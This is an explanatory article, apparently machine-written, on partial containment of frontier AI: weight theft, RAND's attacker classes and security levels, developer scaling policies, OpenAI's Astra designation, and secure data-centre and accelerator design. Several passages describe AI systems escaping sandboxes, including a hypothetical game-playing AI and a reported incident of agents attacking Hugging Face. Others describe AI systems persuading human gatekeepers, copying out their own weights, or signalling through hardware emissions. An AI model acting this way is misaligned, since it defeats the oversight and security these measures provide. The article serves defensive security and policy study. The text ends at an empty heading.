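# Layered partial containment of frontier AI: securing chips and data centres, restricting access, testing in isolation and sharing weights with few partners

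## What partial containment is and what it protects against

Partial containment means limiting where an AI model runs, who can use it, what other systems it can reach and who holds a copy, while still using the model. Developers such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, apply it to frontier models, the most capable models of the day. A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which thieves have reason to want. The model can do serious damage if people misuse it or through its own actions. Containment measures range from locking server rooms to vetting customers.

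### Weights, training and copies

Current AI models are networks of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number, and these numbers are the model weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Accelerators are specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many such calculations quickly. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Each time somebody uses the trained model, accelerators use the weights to compute an answer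 to a question, a process called inference.

Training a model costs far more than running it, which is called inference. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models are old now, but the gap remains. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how the network fits together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much less information and more employees have to know it, and the thief might work it out from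 the weights anyway.

Nobody can recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A developer can close a customer's account because the customer's requests run on the developer's machines, but it cannot control a file on someone else's disk. The new holder can duplicate the file, retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and run it with nobody watching. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. However, a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes their theft easier to spot or block than the theft of a short document.

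A model's abilities can also be copied without taking the file that contains its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the reasoning outputs of its R1 model to fine-tune other models, in one case reportedly for about $10,000. DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, but a customer who can see enough of a rival's outputs can attempt the same thing.

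A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program can act without reaching outside systems. Sandboxes matter because many current models work as agents that write and run code, open files and browse the web. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes the usual ways to build one. The operating system can limit a program to an explicit list of files and resources. A virtual machine goes further by simulating a whole computer inside the real one, which gives the program little control over the actual hardware. Both methods have had security holes.

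### Between isolation and open release

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the rule that a completely isolated program may not call any other program. A model under that rule could not search the web, query a database or test the code it had written. Taken to the limit, isolation would also block the model's answers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Less extreme versions also make a model less useful. One old proposal would let a model answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions, so that it could not persuade its operators to do anything. Babcock and colleagues accept that this would work but object that it would make the model hard to use and study.

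Open release is the other extreme. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. This helps people who want to build on the model or examine it, but the developer can no longer decide who uses it or for what. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. It argues against treating release as a contest between open and closed camps.

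Partial containment lies between unrestricted release and complete isolation. In its most common form, the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers. Customers expect that connection to be open at all hours, and RAND notes that this strictly limits how far a commercial model can be isolated. Any useful model must receive inputs and return outputs, so it can't be completely isolated.

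Some writers doubt that any such arrangement can hold against a sufficiently capable system. *On Controllability of AI* reports a general consensus among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that the containment problem has no computable solution. The proof resembles Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which showed that no general method can decide whether a computation will ever finish. A program could carry out an arbitrary computation and then do harm, so a checker able to decide whether any program would harm people would also have to decide whether that computation finishes.

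The result is sound, but *On Controllability of AI* itself says that it holds only for arbitrary programs, whereas a developer has one particular model to contain. The developer can also cut that model's network connection without predicting what the model would have done with it. The stronger reasons to doubt containment are practical. The barrier may have flaws or hidden channels out of it, and people may open it by mistake or because they were persuaded to.

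### Three failures

The first failure is theft of the model, either by an outsider, who could be anyone from an amateur to a state intelligence service, or by an insider, such as an employee whose job already involves the weights. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 senior people from industry, government and research ranked what the field should do. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could enlarge its market. They do not list a deterrence strategy among the recommendations that overlap with Irregular's services, so commercial interest probably does not explain the top ranking.

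A person with a valid account can misuse a model by asking it for help with attacking a computer network or growing a pathogen. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the user never needs them. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This shows uncertainty about the danger and is not evidence of an attack. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, where AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their operations.

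In the third case, no human intends harm, but the model's own actions reach systems they should not. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. It finds a bug in the game that lets it run code on the simulated console and set the score directly. It then finds a flaw in the software that simulates the console, runs code on the underlying server, and gets an even higher score. It has now escaped two restricted environments and received a large reward each time, and it may discover that the server has an internet connection. The AI needs no malice or even much awareness to do this, only a goal and a flaw in its containment. The example was speculative in 2016. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes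 from this that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

One failure can lead to another. An agent that gains access to its own weights might copy them out, which is a form of theft, and whoever steals a model can misuse it without the developer's filters. Distillation falls between theft and misuse, because a customer can attempt it using only permitted requests. It is still useful to distinguish these failures because they need different protections. Encrypting the stored weights will not stop a customer from asking for malware, and a filter on customers' requests has no effect on a stolen copy that runs without it.

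### Four layers

The protections fall into four groups, or layers, according to what each restricts.

| Layer | What it restricts | Failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and site security | Where the model runs, who can get near the machines, how much data can leave them | Theft, including a model's attempt to copy itself out |
| Restricted access | Which staff, programs and customers can reach the weights, the data or the running model | Theft, especially by insiders; misuse |
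| Isolated testing | What the model can reach during training and tests | The model's own actions |
| Limited release and weight sharing | Who gets the model, how soon, and which organisations hold a copy | Misuse; theft, since fewer copies exist |

No row in the table covers everything, and the third failure is the least covered because, once testing ends and the model is used as an agent, its reach depends mostly on the permissions its users give it. The table also leaves out alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, although containment matters most when alignment is in doubt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists alignment, monitoring and security measures as three safeguards that reinforce each other.

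The layers take effect at different times in a model's life. Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron, which for its first few months is a series of weight files on thousands of accelerators in one data centre. It has no customers and no tools, so the danger is theft. Guards, locked racks and limits on outgoing data provide much of the protection, and rules on access provide the rest. Engineers have to run jobs that use the weights, but RAND points out that most of those jobs do not require unrestricted read access to the whole file. The developer can therefore give staff an interface that lets them use the weights but makes copying difficult.

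Then reinforcement learning begins, and Heron starts to write and execute code. This makes the third failure possible long before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks across the field now emerge earlier, during development. So Heron trains in isolation. OpenAI's current arrangement, adopted after the July incident, is one example. A sandbox limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the entire cluster off from the internet.

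If the test results are good enough, the developer's own staff start to use Heron, and the developer has to loosen its isolation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's policy, lists what employees may connect a model to at this stage: the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Heron can now leak company data or damage a live system. Its accounts and permissions, along with any monitoring the developer runs, limit what it can do. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to a further stage, and Heron's developer also requires one before giving outsiders access. A few vetted customers get access first, through the API, while the weights stay with the developer. Misuse is now the pressing concern, and starting with a small group gives the developer time to see what people try.

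Finally, a trusted partner, perhaps a government agency that cannot send its data outside, receives a copy of the weights to run in its own data centre. The first layer must be set up again at a site the developer does not run, with guards and administrators it did not hire. The developer's filters and logs will not cover this copy unless the agreement requires them and the technology supports them. Two sites now hold Heron, and a thief can target the less secure one. If the developer later publishes the weights, both sites can stop guarding them because, as RAND observes, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

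### Where the idea comes from

Developers borrowed the idea of layered protection from older fields. Nuclear engineers put several barriers between radioactive fuel and the public, including the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment building, so that a crack in one barrier does not release radioactive material. This approach is called defence in depth. AI companies still look to the nuclear industry. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats the safety documentation of aviation and nuclear power as a goal, while acknowledging that their rigour will be hard to match.

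Computer security uses the same term, and Babcock and colleagues applied it to AI along with the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. In their design, an AI must break the inner barriers before it can attack an outer one, and alarms give the developers a chance to shut it down in between. Layers multiply protection only if a single fault cannot defeat them together, and Babcock and colleagues saw that an AI could skip several barriers at once by manipulating the person reading its output or exploiting a flaw in the software that displays it.

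The other source is early writing on advanced AI, which used the terms boxing, containment and confinement. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats them as synonyms. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the broader term capability control for methods that limit what a system can do, and recommended them only as a supplement to shaping its goals. Much of this work concerned a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people. In one experiment, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and talked volunteers into releasing him, even though they stood to lose money. Others later repeated the result. A role-play is weak evidence about machines, but it shows that containment can fail through its human gatekeeper.

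Containing such a formidable opponent called for severe measures, and Babcock and colleagues doubted that any developer with competitors would adopt them. They asked whether less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk, which is the question behind partial containment, and sorted measures by how much of a burden they impose. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy containment severely hinders its use. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for research at the time, but unlikely to be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. Ten years later OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its training environments, which is at least medium containment. The burden a model justifies depends on what it can do and who might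 target it, and RAND's five security levels are an attempt to grade the second factor.

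## Deciding how much protection a model needs

To decide how much protection a model needs, a developer can list the assets it has to protect, test the model for dangerous capabilities, name the attackers it means to resist, and then pick a security level that should stop them. Cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next, so a developer wants the lowest level that is enough.

### Assets and dangerous capabilities

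The weights are usually the first asset listed, and the list has to cover every place where they are kept. RAND distinguishes five: training, research on the finished model, the company's internal use, the public API, and another organisation's machines. Heron, the imagined model whose last copy goes to a partner's data centre, passes through all of them. A thief will go for the least protected copy, which might be one that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot about.

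A developer's methods are a separate asset from its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals a training technique, unlike someone who steals weights, still needs the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but can then use the technique in every later one. Insights are also harder to guard than weights, because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in conversation. A developer may therefore choose different levels of protection for the two assets. The paper gives the example of level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the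 insights, which would make sense if the developer thought attackers were mainly after the weights.

The developer then defines a capability threshold, which is an ability that would call for stronger protection, and tests whether the model has it. If the testers don't try hard enough, they can miss an ability that a determined user would find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as getting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low.

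Results have since become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was getting difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A developer in that position has to decide whether to protect the model as if it had reached the threshold.

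### RAND's attackers and security levels

The best-known method for the last two steps comes from RAND's 2024 study. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior people from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Five of its six authors worked for RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, a security-testing company now called Irregular. The company has a commercial interest in the study's advice, which recommends outside testing from SL2 upwards. But that advice is standard in computer security, and most of the attacks in the study have happened in the real world.

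RAND starts with five classes of attacker, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5. Each security level has the same number as the class it should stop.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level | Example of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication and a log of access to sensitive files |
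| OC2, opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on staff members' own devices |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| OC4, standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
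| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. Its members have skills years ahead of what is publicly known, and the state behind them supplies legal cover, intercepted communications and infrastructure that took decades to build. The most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, but they can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

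RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that had never become public.

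The experts scored each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for how feasible it would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 protection. A defence first appears at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1. If an attack scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five classes, the defence against it would first appear at SL4, and a developer aiming for SL3 could leave that defence out. Eight of the 38 attacks follow this pattern. They are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for a state. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because defences affect one another and a system needs some redundancy.

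A score describes one operation, but an attacker may try many times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). RAND's wording is also more cautious for higher security levels. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, while a developer with an SL5 system "could plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority state operations.

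The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is little public evidence to settle this, since several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The higher levels therefore rest on informed judgement rather than the broad professional consensus behind the lower ones.

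Extra spending on one kind of protection does not make up for a gap in another. If Heron's developer encrypts the weights to SL4 standard but does nothing about bribery, it has not reached SL3. RAND advises developers to put one level properly in place before paying for the next, although a company that needs several levels within a few years should start early on the parts that take longest. The study estimates what each level would take but leaves developers or governments to decide which models need it.

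### How developers tie capability to protection

Developers decide how much protection a model needs using published policies with if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have certain protections in place.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the versions in force until early 2026, a model that reached certain thresholds needed protection at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. It consists of a security standard against theft of the weights and a deployment standard against misuse. The planned security measures included tighter control of individual access, fake weight files to catch intruders, and exercises in which hired testers attack the company as an insider would.

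Also in May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security standard. It excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state, whereas earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3 on this point even though the numbers match.

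Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. Version 3.0, in February, introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all the company's deployed models. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI research, which a model reaches by doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. Version 3.2, later that month, dealt with outside review. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

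OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Engadget's *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* quotes the definition of Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not know about) for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal.

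In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 developers for the nonprofit SaferAI. They found that OpenAI described its security measures for High models in detail, but not those for Critical models. OpenAI also declined to state how much protection against theft would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell which attackers its security is not meant to stop.

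Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, refers to RAND's levels and explains why it pairs each with a given capability, so readers can tell from the level which attackers the protection is not meant to stop. An undated essay by members of the RAND team for the Institute for Progress (IFP) reported that DeepMind planned SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 should stop opportunistic professionals, but it is not meant to stop crime syndicates, insiders or states. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. DeepMind words much of its framework as recommendations, and Stelling and colleagues scored it lower than they would have if it had made firm promises.

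### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model it was testing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert opinion. None of its earlier models had exceeded the High level.

"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than a designation, but OpenAI acted on it at once. It said it would impose stricter security controls, pause internal work on Astra that did not meet them, and work with government agencies and outside testers. The fullest list of the controls comes from a small outlet, The Space Lab, whose *OpenAI Slows Astra Over Possible Critical Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing, restricted access to networks and tools, sandboxed execution and more monitoring.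 Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tested its safeguards more heavily. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described the slowdown as one of the first times a developer had openly held back a model for security reasons.

On 18 August OpenAI gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training: the early evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part.

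OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The designation required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explained that these safeguards may slow or stop users' legitimate activity by wrongly treating it as misuse, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after the designation.

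Because OpenAI acted on a suspicion, Astra's controls were in place more than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for the designation. But the level of protection depended heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. The framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed committed OpenAI to halt further development at a Critical threshold if its controls were inadequate. In August OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, and in September it judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Both decisions may have been right, but the assessed framework gave no detailed standard for Critical models that an outsider could have used to check them. The controls that The Space Lab lists deal mainly with what Astra could reach. They do not include a RAND level or a class of thief that the weights had to withstand, although a model that can break into well-protected systems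 is an obvious target for states.

### Where the laboratories stand

Public evidence about how secure laboratories are consists largely of estimates. Many of RAND's experts believed in 2024 that AI developers and other organisations already had many of the lower-level measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the lowest-level practices for protecting insights. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible. The IFP essay estimates that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and resist a top-priority operation by a highly capable state, and that the United States was years away from having one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 sites.

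These estimates suggest that leading developers meet much of SL1 and SL2 and that none has reached SL5, but they do not show which developers have reached SL3 or SL4. They also come from overlapping groups, since the IFP essay and the security levels share authors.

Stelling and colleagues graded the written promises of 12 companies against 65 criteria. A score of 25% on a criterion meant that a policy addressed it partially, with little information. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For one criterion, companies had to prove that their containment measures, meaning security against theft of the model or its own escape, would meet the company's threshold. Amazon scored highest with 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 25% because they test their measures but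 do not show in advance that these will suffice. The other eight companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantive outside verification, and each scored 25% for it.

Low scores do not prove weak security, because the assessment covered only the companies' policies. A company with strong but secret protection would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises could score well. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy and does not reflect the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which received the highest mark for describing how secure its models must be. Even so, these documents give outsiders little evidence that containment is sufficient. The IFP essay is even more critical of OpenAI, which it says made no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.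 That is hard to reconcile with the detailed measures for High models that Stelling and colleagues found. Their account is the better guide because they published their reasoning and supporting quotations for every score.

### Who sets and grades the thresholds

Critics can fairly object that the companies write and mark these tests themselves, and may change them when a result is inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft thresholds. Anthropic's version 2.2 changed which attackers counted in the month the company first used the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly against those of competitors, so one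 careless developer could give the others a reason to weaken theirs.

Companies can reply that outsiders now have more to examine. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain a quantified account that they can dispute. Under version 3.2 of its policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request external review of those reports and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's framework calls for independent security audits of models rated High. California has added some pressure with SB-53, a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

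This reply answers part of the objection. A competent reviewer with enough access can find out whether a company has misread its tests or failed to install a promised control. However, the Trust doesn't have to request a review, and reviewing a report can't replace trying to break in. Even with outside review, the company still chooses the threshold. For example, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic fully met ASL-3, but that standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders.

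An outside body could set the requirements instead. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four options for AI. They rated self-regulation low on both the security it would achieve and how likely companies would be to comply. They rated government-enforced standards high on both. Such standards could include protection against attacks by states, but would burden developers the most. The ratings are judgements based on interviews and analogies with other industries, because no such regime existed for frontier AI. Mitch and colleagues think the choice depends on how dangerous models could become. Government-led regimes and strict standards may be justified if a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, while a milder view of the danger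 would favour industry certification or voluntary cooperation.

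## Securing data centres and chips

SL5, the highest of RAND's levels, now has a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, describes what a developer would have to build, buy and install to reach that level. The Task Force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting new features into chips. Its acknowledgements include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, so developers took part, but this does not commit either company to following the standard.

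### The path of a weight file

Suppose the weights of Heron, the imagined model from earlier, are on a disk in the developer's data centre and a training job needs them. The file is encrypted, so someone who steals the disk can't read the weights without the key. Encryption also protects the file as it crosses the data centre's internal network to a server, so a person tapping the cable learns little.

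The server has an ordinary processor, called the host, which controls one or more accelerators. On a conventional server, the host decrypts the file and copies the weights into the accelerators' memory. Anyone who controls the host can then read the weights, including an administrator or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can also read them. On NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, for example, the hypervisor has full access to the memory of both the server and the accelerator when the chip's confidential mode is off, according to an article in ACM Queue.

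Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data from the host machine during processing. According to NVIDIA, older methods protected data in storage and in transit but left it vulnerable while in use. When the H100's confidential mode is on, the hypervisor cannot read the protected virtual machine or the accelerator's memory.

The accelerator still has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so they exist in readable form inside the chip and its memory. A thief would have to attack the hardware to read them there, which tamper protection is meant to prevent. Frontier models are too large for one accelerator, so pieces of the weights and intermediate results travel between chips. A tap on those links could expose them unless the chips encrypt the traffic. Training changes the weights continually, and the job periodically saves a new copy to disk. The accelerator must encrypt that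 copy before the host can access it.

### The site

The SL5 draft bases its building requirements on the US government's rules for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the secure rooms where officials handle certain classified intelligence. Any system that can reach protected data over a network must be in a "Red Zone" built to these rules. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and ducts and cables must not leave gaps. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with interlocking doors, so an intruder can't slip in behind somebody with a pass. Two authorised people must be inside at all times.

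Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals and causes small changes in power use, and a well-equipped spy can extract information from both. A Red Zone therefore needs radio shielding and specially conditioned power, and staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, though Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. They add that an advanced model might vary the emissions of its own hardware to send messages out, a risk that older rules for secure rooms did not have to consider.

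The network inside is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Within it, weight enclaves further isolate the weights and the few systems that must read them. The network can still cover several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, if every building meets the same requirements. Staffing is one reason to allow this. In her talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, said it would be extremely hard to get all the leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert.

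Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one has a programming error or a backdoor, the other still protects the traffic from a spy on the line. Both devices must reach level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. Using two devices makes the link less reliable. Each should stop all traffic when it fails, because it might otherwise let data through unencrypted, so a failure in either one cuts the link. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to work out how to provide backups. Traffic from the weight enclaves must also run through hardened, alarmed conduits when it leaves a Red Zone, even though it is encrypted.

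A developer cannot sell access to an air-gapped model through an internet API. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to accept this once AI can do most AI research, because a model will then earn more by speeding up the company's own work than by serving customers. That might be right for a few models, but a developer that still depends on customers would need another copy of the weights on a connected system, and a thief would try to steal that copy instead. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

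It is also unclear how far an SL5 certificate could be trusted. A government secure room needs official approval, but the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask for advice on whether internal approval gives meaningful assurance. The developers' own safety policies have the same weakness.

### What the chip has to do

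The draft's accelerator requirements are meant to keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the host, taps the wiring or physically attacks the chip. Heron's developer would load the model onto a compliant accelerator as follows.

During manufacture, the chip's maker embeds a secret key that the host computer cannot read. This key gives the chip an identity that another machine cannot fake. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware, the basic software that controls its functions, carries the maker's digital signature. It rejects any other firmware, even if an attacker has full control of the host. This check has to come first because someone who could replace the firmware could switch off the other protections.

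The chip then records the software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. This process, called attestation, cryptographically proves the chip's identity and what software it is running. The developer's key server, which can be in another city, verifies the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. If the signature is valid and the software is approved, the server releases the key to Heron's weights. The server doesn't need to trust the host that relayed the record, because the host cannot forge the signature.

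Next, the accelerator blocks the host from its memory before decrypting the weights, because otherwise the host could briefly read them. The accelerator controls the block, so the host's administrator cannot lift it. When a job needs many accelerators, they verify one another's identities and encrypt everything they exchange. When results or new weights have to leave the accelerator, it encrypts them before restoring the host's access to its memory.

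Only signed code may run on the chip, including the firmware and the small programs that carry out each mathematical operation. Signatures alone are not enough, because an attacker who controls the host might extract the weights piece by piece by calling approved programs in an unintended order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The firmware could enforce an approved sequence of operations, or the developer could merge the small programs into a few larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. Merging needs no help from the chip's maker but makes the software more complicated. Nobody has yet shown that either defence is practical for everything a developer does with a model, from training to research on its inner workings.

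Finally, the chip must resist or detect tampering, and it may erase its secrets in response. This protection has to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the key store, because the weights are readable in the cores and memory while the chip is working.

### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators still fell short of these requirements in early 2026. The draft calls for accelerators that defend themselves without relying on the host. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, however, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the host processor. An attacker who breaks the host processor's protection can undermine the accelerator's as well.

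The other large gap is that the makers' threat models, which state what kinds of attack a product should resist, exclude physical attack. The draft cites NVIDIA's own publications for both points, including the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Commercial chips also have no mechanism against composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, improves on commercial chips by removing the user's need to trust the host processor and by checking the sequence of operations in firmware.

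Confidential computing has also been limited in scale. A frontier model needs many accelerators working together, so protecting them one at a time does little for it. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed confidential computing for single Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, and a separate feature, Protected PCIe, for servers with eight Hopper accelerators (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises a newer product, Vera Rubin NVL72, that protects a whole rack with little loss of speed. If it performs as advertised, it removes a serious obstacle to using confidential computing for large models, but protecting more chips at once does not make them resistant to physical attack.

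Speed looks like less of an obstacle. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, reports that inference with confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed. That is the best case, and results will vary with the model and hardware, so Gekker and colleagues want researchers to develop thorough benchmarks.

They also report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to inference in commercial clouds. Training has received less attention, although it exposes equally sensitive material, such as unfinished copies of the weights. Each chipmaker's attestations work differently, and there is no common standard for checking them. The checks also need to be done correctly. The H100, for example, has a special mode for software developers. According to ACM Queue, the attestation report shows when that mode is on, but this only helps if the system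 that receives the report checks for it.

### Attacks on the hardware

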